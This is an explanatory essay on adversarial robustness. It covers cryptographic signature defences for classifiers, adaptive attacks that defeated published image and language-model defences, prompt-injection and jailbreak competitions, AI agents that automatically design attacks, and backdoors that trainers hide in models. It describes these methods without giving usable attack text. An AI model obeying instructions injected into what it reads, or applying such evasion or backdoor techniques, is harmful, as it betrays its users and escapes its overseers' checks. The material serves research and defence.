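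The simplest version would use one key pair for all inputs, but then the learner would need the public key as well as the examples. Garg and colleagues wanted a standard learning task, where the learner gets only examples. If a task could include extra information, that information could be a robust classifier, and the learner would have nothing to learn. They therefore gave each input its own key pair. Whoever makes an example generates the pair, signs the picture with the private key and attaches the public key.

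Fresh keys create a new weakness, because an attacker can generate their own key pair, sign an altered picture and substitute their public key for the original. An error-correcting code prevents this by storing the key with enough redundancy that a decoder can recover it even after some of the stored bits have changed. The attacker's budget is too small to make the decoder return a different key.

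For example, suppose the public key has 256 bits and the signature has 512. The code stretches the key to 10,000 bits and corrects up to 1,000 errors, and the attacker may change 1,000 bits in total. Changing only the signature doesn't help the attacker, because h still receives the original picture, and changing the stored key doesn't help because the decoder corrects the errors. Flipping 20 bits of the picture would make h misclassify it, but the old signature would no longer be valid, so the attacker needs a new one that the original key accepts. A polynomial-time attacker cannot produce it. An unbounded attacker can try all 2^512 possible signatures until one passes, and then needs at most 20 + 512 = 532 changes, which is fewer than the 1,000 allowed.

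The general statement is Theorem 8 in the paper. Let α be the ordinary error rate of h, and n the length of the stored key. A polynomial-time attacker who may change a certain fixed fraction of n bits wins the security game with probability at most α plus a negligible amount. If ℓ is the length of the signature, then for unbounded attackers

risk of the new classifier with budget b + ℓ ≥ risk of h with budget b

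The signature can be very short compared with n if some one-way functions take exponential time to invert. The unbounded attacker then needs only a tiny fraction of a budget that is still too small for the polynomial-time attacker. The proof is a reduction, like the one for RSA signatures. An altered picture that passes the check comes with a valid signature that nobody holding the private key made, so running the attacker produces a forgery.

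The signature makes the new classifier reject every altered picture, even one that has only lost a little detail to compression, but it does not make h any more reliable. An attacker can stop the classifier from answering by flipping a single bit, and the game does not count that as a win for the attacker. The guarantee also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Anyone can generate keys, so an attacker who could replace the whole input would sign an adversarial picture with a new key and pass the check.

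### A classifier that always has to answer

A car that has to read a traffic sign in real time may not be able to refuse an input. Garg and colleagues therefore designed a second task, in which the classifier must always answer 0 or 1. Each input contains a string and a public key, both protected by error-correcting codes, along with n copies of a possible signature on the string. The copied signature is valid if the label is 1 and is a random, invalid string if the label is 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy passes signature verification.

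An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling all n copies, which takes at least n changes and exceeds the budget. Turning a 0 into a 1 takes only one valid signature, but a polynomial-time attacker cannot forge one, so the risk from such attackers is negligible (Theorem 14). An unbounded attacker can forge a signature and write it over one copy. This works on every input labelled 0, which is half of them, so the classifier is wrong half the time.

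The gap between almost zero and one half is specific to this classifier, and a different classifier for the same task can avoid it. Even an unbounded attacker could not fool a classifier that answered 1 only if most of the copies were valid, because the budget is too small to change half the copies. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. To get a stronger result, they applied their first construction to tasks where, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can find a fully robust classifier. (Bubeck, Degwekar and others had constructed such tasks to study limits on the learner, not the attacker.) An unbounded attacker can then defeat any classifier an efficient learner produces, although a classifier exists that resists every polynomial-time attacker.

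### Any such gap requires hard problems

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse, Theorem 18. Suppose polynomial-time attackers beat a learner's classifiers with probability at most α, unbounded attackers beat them with probability at least β, and β exceeds α by more than a negligible amount. Suppose also that examples are easy to generate and distances are easy to measure. Then NP contains problems that are hard on average. More precisely, an efficient program can generate puzzles that almost always have a solution, but no efficient program can solve them more than negligibly often.

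The puzzles come from the classifier. The program trains a classifier, draws a fresh example, and writes the question "does any input within the budget get a wrong label?" as a logical formula. Any solution to the formula is an adversarial example. Suppose adversarial examples exist 60 per cent of the time (β), but an efficient attacker finds them at most 5 per cent of the time (α). Then about 600 of every 1,000 formulas have solutions, and the attacker solves at most 50 on average. The program combines the 1,000 formulas into one puzzle, which is solved by solving any 325 of them. The puzzle almost always has a solution, but an attacker who averages 50 can solve 325 formulas at most about 15 per cent of the time. Requiring solutions to many of these puzzles at once makes the attacker's chance of success negligible.

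Nobody has proved that NP contains problems of this kind, so a developer claiming computational robustness needs a hardness assumption, and the theorem does not supply a well-studied one. The puzzles are also less useful than those cryptographers rely on, because the program generates a hard puzzle without its solution, and making a key requires generating both together. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational robustness would imply that one-way functions exist.

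### A fast attack on independent coordinates

Two of the same researchers had earlier published a result that suggested the opposite. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) considered inputs with n statistically independent coordinates, meaning that knowing some of them gives no information about the others. They showed that if a classifier is wrong on a constant share of such inputs, a polynomial-time attacker can make it wrong on almost all of them by changing a number of coordinates proportional to √n. For 10,000 coordinates, √n is 100.

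Suppose 10,000 people each toss a coin, and the side that comes up more often wins. The number of heads averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone who can turn over 100 coins after seeing them all can make heads win unless fewer than about 4,900 heads came up, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. Being able to turn over 1 per cent of the coins therefore raises the chance of heads winning from about 50 to 98 per cent.

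Mahloujifar and Mahmoody extended this to any rule that turns n independent random values into a yes or no. In their attack, "yes" means that the classifier gets the input wrong. With a majority vote, the cheat knows which coins to turn over, but with an arbitrary classifier the attacker has to find out which coordinates matter. The attacker goes through them in order, keeping track of the chance of an error if all the later coordinates came out at random. To estimate this chance, the attacker fills in the later coordinates at random many times and checks how often the classifier is wrong. At each coordinate, the attacker applies a threshold τ:

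1. If some value would raise the chance of an error by at least τ, the attacker uses that value.
2. If the actual value would lower the chance by at least τ, the attacker replaces it with the best value found.
3. Otherwise the attacker leaves the coordinate alone.

Each coordinate left alone changes the chance of an error by less than τ. These changes mostly cancel out, so over n coordinates they typically add up to no more than about τ√n. If the classifier's initial error rate is μ and τ is well below μ/√n, the changes are very unlikely to bring the chance down to zero. After the last coordinate, the classifier is either right or wrong, so the chance is 0 or 1, and it is nearly always 1. Replacing a coordinate raises the chance by at least τ on average compared with leaving it alone. Since the chance can't exceed 1, the attacker makes at most about 1/τ replacements on average, which is a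 multiple of √n.

The idea came from an attack by Kalai, Komargodski and Raz on protocols in which people who don't trust each other agree on a random bit. When participants sent messages longer than one bit, the attack took exponential time and the attacker couldn't always choose which result to favour. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody solved both problems by letting the attacker see each value before deciding whether to replace it.

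### How many changes and how much time

To raise the error rate from μ to ρ, the attack by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody needs an average of at most

(2/μ) × √( n × ln( 2 / (1 − ρ) ) )

changes. With n = 10,000, an initial error rate of one half and a target of 99 per cent, this comes to about 920. If the classifier starts with an error rate of 1 per cent, the formula gives more than 10,000 changes, which is no use because there are only 10,000 coordinates. At that error rate, the bound says something only when n exceeds about 212,000.

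Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed most of this dependence on the initial error rate. Their attacker compares values by the ratio by which they change the chance of an error, so a rise from 1 to 2 per cent counts as much as a rise from 20 to 40. In an idealised version, where the attacker knows every chance exactly, the average number of changes is at most √(2n ln(1/μ)) for n coordinates and an initial error rate of μ. For 10,000 coordinates, that is about 300 if the initial error rate is 1 per cent and about 530 if it is one in a million. The practical version estimates the chances by sampling and runs in polynomial time as long as the initial error rate is not negligible. High accuracy therefore gives a classifier for independent coordinates little protection.

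Etesami and colleagues also proved that two simpler kinds of attack need exponentially many queries against some classifiers. One chooses all its queries in advance, and the other tests only inputs within the perturbation budget. The successful attack also queries inputs far from the original to learn which coordinates matter. Even a very long search near the original input can therefore miss an attack that a better algorithm would find quickly.

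However, a polynomial-time attack is not necessarily practical. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's bound on the running time grows as n^12. For 10,000 coordinates this is 10^48 steps, about three billion times as many as it takes to try every 128-bit key. The bound is very conservative, and a real attacker could use rougher estimates. If each coordinate had two possible values and a million runs of the classifier per estimate were enough, the attack would take about 20 billion runs. The attacker would also need the right answer for each of those inputs to know whether the classifier was wrong, which for photographs could mean asking a person.

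The same method works on training data. The theory of machine learning usually assumes that training examples are independent, whereas pixels in a photograph are far from it. Suppose a learner given a million random examples has a 50 per cent chance of producing a classifier that mislabels one particular image. An attacker can raise this chance to 99 per cent by replacing an average of about 9,200 examples, less than 1 per cent of the total, with other correctly labelled ones. But the attacker has to rerun the learner on a huge number of randomly completed training sets, which would take an infeasible amount of computation for a large model.

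### Why the two results are consistent

The fast attack fails against the signature-based classifier because it needs inputs with independent coordinates, and signed inputs don't have them. When coordinates are independent, the attacker can change a few and the rest remain as plausible as before. The signature in a signed input depends on the whole picture, so changing even one bit of the picture makes the signature invalid.

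Etesami and colleagues extended their attack to sequences in which later values depend on earlier ones, but in that setting the later values are generated again after each change. A signed picture would therefore get a new key and a new signature. In the example with a 10,000-bit stored key, a different key changes more than 2,000 of those bits, twice the attacker's budget.

Neither theorem covers photographs. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and Etesami and colleagues say their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice. But photographs don't contain anything like a signature either, and Garg and colleagues list computational robustness for natural tasks such as image classification as an open question.

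The researchers who first proved that computational hardness can help a classifier are fairly optimistic about relying on it. They point out that the number of ways to alter a large input is exponential, as in cryptography, and that some trained classifiers seem to resist attack better than anyone can certify. They suggest looking for certificates that hold only against computationally bounded attackers, which might guarantee more than existing ones do.

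The construction by Garg and colleagues gives little support for the hope that attacks on a trained network are hard to compute, because all of its hardness comes from the digital signature. A large search space does not make an attack hard either. Simple substitution ciphers have a huge number of possible keys and are still easy to break. A certificate of the kind Garg and colleagues propose would need a reduction from some hard problem to finding adversarial examples for a trained network, and their construction provides no clear way to get one.

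### Noisy channels and Bloom filters

The signature-based classifier resembles older constructions, such as certain error-correcting codes, in which limiting an attacker's computing power makes an impossible task possible. If an adversary may flip a quarter of the bits in a long transmission, no ordinary code can both guarantee recovery and send information at a reasonable rate, because the damaged string may be as close to another valid message as to the one sent. In 1994 Richard Lipton proposed assuming that the adversary has limited computing power. The sender and receiver share a short secret and use it to scramble the transmission, so the adversary cannot tell which bits would do the most damage.

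*Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise* (Micali, Peikert and colleagues, 2005) replaced the shared secret with a public key. The sender signs the message before encoding it. If the errors leave the receiver with several candidate messages, the receiver keeps the one with a valid signature. This method can correct any fixed share of errors below one half, so a long enough code can tolerate errors in 49 per cent of its bits, almost twice the classical limit.

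A Bloom filter is closer to a classifier. It stores a set in compressed form and is used to check whether an item belongs to that set. It returns yes for every member and, to save memory, also wrongly returns yes for a small share ε of other items. An email provider might use one to store approved senders. A spammer could open accounts, see which ones get through, and use the results to find other addresses the filter would wrongly approve.

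Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, turned this into a security game. The attacker chooses the set, submits queries one at a time while seeing the answers, and wins by naming a new item that the filter wrongly accepts. The filter is secure if the attacker wins with probability at most about ε, the chance that a single guess would succeed. They proved that a filter smaller than the full list can be secure against polynomial-time attackers if and only if one-way functions exist. They scramble each item with a secret cipher before storing it or looking it up, so the answers give no useful information about other items.

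This protection takes very little memory. For a million addresses and an error rate of one in a thousand, the filter needs about 10 million bits, and a cipher key adds perhaps 128. Naor and Yogev also designed a filter that is secure against attackers who have unlimited computing power but can make only t queries. Its memory grows in proportion to t, so a billion queries would require roughly a billion extra bits. Storing the addresses exactly, at 20 characters each, would take 160 million bits and produce no errors. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025) continues this work with a later version of the same game.

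A secure Bloom filter still makes mistakes, and an attacker who tries a thousand addresses will find about one. It guarantees that finding one mistake doesn't help the attacker find the next. Universal jailbreaks show that chatbots lack this property. The guarantee also depends on keeping the filter's key secret, because anyone with the key and the stored data could test addresses on their own computer and find as many false approvals as they liked.

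Scrambling works for a Bloom filter because similar addresses don't need similar answers. An image classifier can label new pictures only because similar pictures tend to have the same label, and a cipher would destroy the similarities the classifier learns from. The designer of a code or Bloom filter also chooses how to encode each item, whereas the designer of an image classifier usually has to accept whatever images the camera produces.

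### Detecting an attack or answering correctly anyway

Garg and colleagues' first classifier refuses to answer when it detects tampering. A defender might prefer to give the right answer instead, which Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) call mitigation in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*. In their game, a trainer gives a model f to the attacker but may keep some information private. The attacker returns a batch of inputs, which can differ from ordinary inputs in any way. A defender using detection must then flag the batch if f gets too many of the inputs wrong. A defender using mitigation may compute new answers, and must flag the batch only if too many of those are wrong. All three parties run in polynomial time, and the attacker and defender may each draw far fewer labelled examples than the trainer.

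For classification, a detector exists if and only if a mitigator does. A detector becomes a mitigator by returning f's answers along with its flag. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender runs it and compares its answers with f's. Suppose the permitted error rate is 1 per cent and the batch contains 1,000 ordinary inputs. Each set of answers will almost always have at most 20 errors, so the two sets differ in at most 40 places. The detector therefore flags any batch with more than 40 differences. If f makes more than 70 errors on an attacker's batch and the detector doesn't flag it, the mitigator must have made more than 30 errors, which its guarantee makes unlikely. Florian Tramèr proved a related equivalence in 2022 for attackers with a perturbation budget, but his conversion could take an impractical amount of computing, while Gluch and Goldwasser's is efficient.

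Comparing two models' answers fails to detect attacks on generative models, because a prompt can have many good answers. Two reliable models will usually answer in different words, so a difference between them doesn't indicate an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task for which mitigation works but detection is impossible. Their proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: signatures that are especially hard to forge, short proofs that reveal nothing beyond the fact proved, and encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

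Each input in this task has a difficulty level, and a correct answer to an input at level k is itself an input at level k + √k or higher. Each training example contains a new signature, and an input at level k carries a proof that its maker had k different signatures. A model trained on about 10,000 examples can therefore produce correct answers only up to about level 10,000. The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds the model its own answers, which get harder each time. After about 200 rounds, the model receives an input it can't answer correctly.

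The attacker then encrypts the hard input. Half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted too, so a polynomial-time detector can't detect that this one is unusual. A mitigator doesn't need to detect this. It draws fresh examples, in a number proportional to √10,000 = 100, and uses them to build a slightly stronger model that can answer. The attacker can't produce a much harder input, because the first model's answers stop at about level 10,100.

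This defence works because the attacker practised on a weaker model than the one that answers. In Gluch and Goldwasser's game, the attacker submits only one batch. An attacker with more tries could submit the stronger model's answers as new, harder inputs, and the defender would have to keep drawing fresh examples to stay ahead. The task is also as artificial as Garg and colleagues' signed pictures, and its hardness again comes from cryptography built into the inputs. The lesson for chatbots is that a filter may be unable to recognise a dangerous prompt even when a more careful model could respond to it safely.

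The equivalence for classifiers assumes an honest trainer. Gluch and Goldwasser cite earlier work by Goldwasser and others in which a dishonest trainer hides a signature check inside a neural network. Whoever holds the private key can then slightly alter any input to make the network misclassify it. People who can only run the network cannot detect the backdoor, because of the same computational hardness that protects Garg and colleagues' classifier.

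### Authenticated inputs

Engineers can use the signature check without the rest of the construction. A hospital scanner could sign each image at capture, and a diagnostic program could reject any image without a valid signature from a scanner on its list. Because the list of trusted keys is fixed, an attacker gains nothing by generating a new key, so the guarantee doesn't need a perturbation budget. An intruder on the hospital's network would have to forge a signature or steal a scanner's private key to get an altered scan accepted. The signature would also have to cover the patient's identity and the time to stop the intruder from substituting another patient's scan.

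The program would reject scans that staff had cropped or compressed for good reasons, unless an authorised device signed them again. A signature also doesn't protect against anything that happens before signing. If someone puts stickers on a road sign, a car's camera will still produce a validly signed picture of it, and the classifier may misread the sign.

Signatures could also help an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its owner's behalf, tell the owner's commands from text on a web page. A separate program could label only the messages the owner has signed as commands. But the model still has to read the web page to do its work, and it may follow unsigned instructions there. A firmer guarantee requires checking the agent's actions outside the model, as in the earlier example of signed payments. Signatures offer even less protection against jailbreaks, because the person who writes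 the prompt is also entitled to sign it.

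## Does surviving known attacks predict surviving stronger ones?

Digital signatures can't stop stickers from fooling a road-sign classifier, or a user from jailbreaking a chatbot. The usual evidence that these systems are safe is that known attacks have failed. That evidence is useful only to the extent that future attacks resemble the known ones. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the best case that a single attack can stand in for a very large class of others.

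### The case for one universal attack

Their attack was projected gradient descent, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes as the standard benchmark. It works like a climb in which height is the model's error, a number that grows as the model becomes less confident in the correct label. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose the attacker may change each of them by up to 8 steps out of 255. The attacker starts from a random point within this budget and repeats two operations:

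1. Calculate the gradient, which shows for each number whether raising it would increase or reduce the error. Move every number a little, say 2 steps, in the direction that increases the error.
2. If a number is now more than 8 steps from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.

With α for the size of the step, each round computes

new x = clip( x + α × sign( gradient of the error at x ) )

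A value that was originally 100 always ends a round between 92 and 108. Calculating the whole gradient takes a few times as long as running the model once, while testing each number separately would take more than 3,000 runs.

Projected gradient descent can get stuck at a local maximum of the model's error and miss larger errors elsewhere. To see whether this happened, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. For each image, the final errors were close together, with no outliers, even though the end points were far apart. They conjectured that no attacker relying only on gradients would do much better. If so, a model that withstood projected gradient descent would withstand all such attackers. They compared this class of attackers to the polynomial-time attackers of cryptography.

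The experiment is good evidence about random starts. None of the 100,000 starts produced an outlier, so by the 3/n rule, starting points that lead to a much higher error make up at most about 0.003 per cent of the allowed region. In 3,072 dimensions that could still be an enormous number of points, and Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated higher peaks may exist. The comparison with cryptography is weaker, because a polynomial-time attacker may use any method that finishes in time, while a gradient-based attacker has to use gradients. Mądry and colleagues defend this restriction on the grounds that nearly everyone in machine learning optimises with gradients. But that describes researchers' habits, and Goldreich advised cryptographers to make no assumptions about an attacker's strategy.

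The conjecture also suggested a defence. In adversarial training, the designer attacks each training image and teaches the model to label the altered version correctly. Training looks for the model parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed changes δ of error(θ, x + δ, y) ]

If the designer could compute the inner maximum exactly and found it small for an image, they would know that the image had no adversarial example. Projected gradient descent gives only a lower bound on the maximum, but a certificate needs an upper bound. On CIFAR-10, the trained model correctly labelled 87.3 per cent of unaltered images and 45.8 per cent of images altered by the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. They invited other researchers to find stronger attacks.

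### Hidden gradients

Gradient-based attacks also fail when the model has no useful gradient to follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted by a leading machine learning conference that year, whose designers claimed without proof that they resisted an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

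Thermometer encoding is an example. It replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.68 leaves the row unchanged, so the attacker can't use the gradient to decide how to change the pixel. Adversarial examples still exist, however. Athalye and colleagues calculated gradients from a smooth approximation of the encoding, used them to alter images, and tested those images on the real model, whose accuracy fell to zero.

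Another defence resized each image at random before classifying it. Its designers dismissed a stronger attack, one that accounts for many different resizings, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over random resizings, and accuracy again fell to zero. The table compares results when the attacker can change each pixel by up to about 8 steps out of 255.

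| Defence | Accuracy against the designers' gradient-based attack | Accuracy against Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46% | 47% |
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which tries to clean the image first | 46% | 9% |

Apart from adversarial training, the defences in the table made one search method fail without making adversarial examples hard to compute. The designers had no reduction, which would have covered every search method. They ran a search until it stalled and inferred that the defence was robust. Etesami and colleagues' results for independent coordinates prove that one kind of search can fail where another succeeds.

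Designers can at least check whether their search for attacks is working. An attacker with full access can do anything an outsider can, so if outsiders do better, the full-access attack is a poor one. This happened with thermometer encoding, where the designers' own gradient-based attack left the combined version with 80 per cent accuracy, but images prepared on a different model reduced it to 67 per cent. Similarly, allowing larger changes to the image should never make attacks less successful, and an attacker allowed unlimited changes should always succeed, because they can replace the whole image.

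Athalye and colleagues also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. They argue that if breaking one model takes a second and breaking another takes ten, the second model is no more robust for it. This is right for a factor of ten, because an attacker can easily do ten times the computation. A factor of 2^80 would be a real defence, but there is no reason to expect hiding a gradient to slow an attack that much.

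Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of an undefended or otherwise ordinary model.

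The designers had often reused an adaptive attack written for a different defence. Some had also maximised the wrong quantity, one that could be high even when the model still gave the right label, so even a perfect search might have failed. In some cases, Tramèr and colleagues did better with methods that use no gradients, which is evidence against treating gradient-based search as universal. All the techniques they needed were already well known.

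### What held up

Adversarial training survived, as did a variant with a reported accuracy of only 16 per cent against perturbations half as large. Both papers had reported that attacks often succeeded. Most of the defences that failed had been presented as giving stronger protection, or similar protection with less computation.

Adversarial training has improved a good deal since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model keeps 75.28 per cent accuracy at the attack budget Mądry and colleagues used, compared with their 45.8 per cent. It labels 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly, whereas the best ordinary model labels 99.5 per cent correctly, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on these images. On ImageNet, with half the attack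 budget, the 30 robust models average 47 per cent accuracy under attack.

These figures are upper limits, because a new attack can only lower them. Certificates give lower limits. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* lists 40.4 per cent as the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. The two numbers come from different networks, but the gap suggests that about a third of the images have neither a known adversarial example nor a proof that none exists. If computational robustness occurs in ordinary classifiers, it should be among these images. But failed attacks alone can't show whether an image has no adversarial examples, has some that are hard to find, or was just searched poorly.

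Even the 75 per cent figure applies only to small changes to every pixel, and the test did not include stickers. Athalye and colleagues note that training against such pixel changes gives limited protection when the attacker uses a different measure of distance.

### Twelve defences for language models

Language models face prompt injection as well as jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping that someone else's AI agent will read and obey them. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Some add warnings to the prompt, while others train the model on examples of attacks, use a separate filter, or run a hidden test that a manipulated model should fail. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but many had only replayed fixed lists of old attacks or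 run standard ones not adapted to the defence.

For most of the prompt injection tests, Nasr and colleagues used an automated search. One language model proposed texts, another scored how close each came to working, and the search built on the best ones, using up to 800 queries per scenario. Across all their methods, attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of a prompt, had held a fixed set of attacks to as little as 1 per cent, but the search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. For Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. A filter called PIGuard kept the rate to 71 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed by the agent it protected fell from 74 to 39 per cent.

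When the search succeeded, it usually did so quickly. In tests of seven defences on four models, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110. No defence raised a model's median more than about fourfold. Measured by the effort an attack required, most of these defences added very little protection.

MELON, one of the defences with a hidden test, relies partly on attackers not knowing the test. The search beat it 76 per cent of the time without that knowledge and 95 per cent of the time with it. If MELON's designers had followed Kerckhoffs's principle and treated the test as known to attackers, they would have assumed the higher figure from the start.

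Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants collectively beat every challenge. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the challenges. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each challenge and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search. A developer who had tested only with this search would still have missed weaknesses in almost a third of these challenges.

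The study left out one group of defences because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. In these designs, the agent makes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so the text can't add a step. This works only for tasks the agent can plan in advance, and it makes the agent noticeably less useful. But the protection comes from the system's design, so it doesn't depend on which attacks are already known.

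Defences can still score well against a fixed set of attacks. In *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaks against AI agents, one defence cut the success rate of three attack methods to zero but let two others succeed 66 and 46 per cent of the time. A filter called Prompt Guard stopped every attack in the review. A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had beaten a filter of the same name more than 90 per cent of the time, although they were testing prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. An attack success rate of zero on a fixed set may therefore mean only that nobody in the test was trying to beat that particular filter.

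### Public competitions

A larger competition in March and April 2025 tested 22 models in 44 scenarios, such as a medical assistant that must not reveal another patient's records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts for a share of $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29, and every model failed repeatedly in every scenario.

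The organisers, from the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. One attempt per scenario broke most models in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, and ten attempts broke most of them in nearly all scenarios. The two models that had not been in the competition did no better than the others.

Attacks that beat the most robust models usually worked on less robust ones too. Surviving a strong attack is therefore some evidence that a model will survive weaker attacks of the same kind. But developers need to know whether a model that survived the attacks they tried will also survive stronger ones, and the competition provides no evidence that it will. They also can't assume that the next model will be safer because it is more capable, since the organisers found little consistent relation between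 a model's ability and its resistance to attack.

Some agents may since have become harder to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition that covered 41 kinds of bad behaviour. The organisers had no successful attack for some combinations of model and behaviour. The scenarios were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

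### AI systems that write the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs an attack designed for it. If so, the shortage of skilled people would limit how many defences could be broken. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could design these attacks. It collected 51 implementations of image defences from research papers and 24 tidier ones written as exercises for students. An agent succeeded if it wrote a program that altered 1,000 images within the budget and cut the defended model's accuracy to below half its normal level.

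The best agent on the research code broke 11 of the 51 defences. Another agent broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 6 of the 51. An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. The best agent never got as far as attacking half of the 40 defences it failed to break, because it couldn't get their code into a usable form. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of a software library. These defences survived for reasons unrelated to their robustness. When an agent did get the code running, hidden gradients often stopped it. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published later in 2025, a combination of agents broke 37 per cent of the research defences and 87 per cent of the exercises.

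By 2026, agents could devise new attack methods as well as apply old ones. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that received 33 published methods for attacking language models, a fixed computing budget and a program for scoring new ideas. They repeatedly wrote, tested and revised their own methods. Their best method got 32 out of 40 dangerous questions past an open-weight safety filter from OpenAI, compared with 19 for the best published method. Against the largest version of Meta-SecAlign, the agents' method succeeded every time, compared with 82 per cent for the best earlier method after careful tuning. The agents had developed that method on unrelated models and for a different task.

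Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning published methods. New ideas were rare, and the agents did far worse when they started without the collection. This makes the result more worrying for defenders, because a defence could withstand each known attack separately and still fail against a combination of them. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any new defence. Its methods need access to the model's weights, so attackers can't use them directly on a model whose weights are secret. But *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports a fully automated attack that found universal jailbreaks without access to the weights, even against the Anthropic classifiers that human testers had spent thousands of hours attacking.

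### Why failed attacks count for more with ciphers

Cryptographers also rely on failed attacks, but over a much longer period. People have been publicly trying to break RSA since the 1970s, whereas the image defences of 2018 had faced few attackers besides their own designers. Athalye and colleagues published their results before the conference where the defence papers were due to be presented.

A cipher also stays the same while people attack it, whereas AI developers keep replacing their models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on three Anthropic models, using the same 7,826 harmful requests. The attacks produced 1,315 confirmed harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from its successor, Fable 5.1. Predicting Fable 5.1's failures from Fable 5's results would have underestimated them by about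 half.

It is clear whether an attack on a cipher or signature has succeeded, and the same is true for image classifiers once the attack budget is fixed. For chatbots, someone has to judge whether an answer was harmful. The study of the three Anthropic models counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Nasr and colleagues warn that AI judges can be fooled, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. A judge that misses harmful answers makes a defence look stronger than it is, and the error is easy to overlook because researchers have little reason to re-examine an attack that seems to have failed.

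Adversarial training was tested in some of the ways a cipher is. Mądry and colleagues described their model openly, defined exactly what counted as a successful attack and invited people to try. They reported that the model classified 46 per cent of attacked inputs correctly, and that figure held up when Athalye and colleagues tested it. But cryptographers would abandon a cipher that could be broken for more than half of its keys. The result is an estimate of how often attacks succeed, which is useful for comparing models but is not a reason to think that attacks are hard.

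A chatbot developer who wanted the kind of evidence that exists for AES would have to publish the safeguards, define exactly what counts as a break, and leave the system unchanged for years while people attacked it. The developer would therefore have to give up patching, one of the few protections a hosted model has against a jailbreak someone has already found.

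## What can be guaranteed when the AI system has more computing power than its checker?

Years of public attacks on an unchanged model could still miss a flaw that its trainer planted. The trainer knows where the flaw is and may have far more computing power than the customer who tests the model. A person who checks the work of a capable AI system faces the same imbalance. Hardness assumptions normally protect the defender, but if the defender has less computing power than the attacker, a problem that nobody can solve in time may protect the attacker instead.

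### Flaws that no efficient test can find

Suppose a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers an accurate classifier with a hidden backdoor. Using a secret key, the company can slightly alter any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that the bank may have no practical way of detecting the backdoor.

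Their most general theorem covers the signature-based backdoor mentioned earlier, which a dishonest trainer can put into any classifier. If secure digital signatures exist, someone who can only run the classifier will not find, in polynomial time, even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help them produce a new one.

A stronger theorem covers testers who have the whole network and its training data. It applies to two simple training methods. It holds for one based on random Fourier features if certain lattice problems are hard, and for one that uses a single layer of random ReLU units if it is hard to find a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. In both cases the trainer runs the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method starts from.

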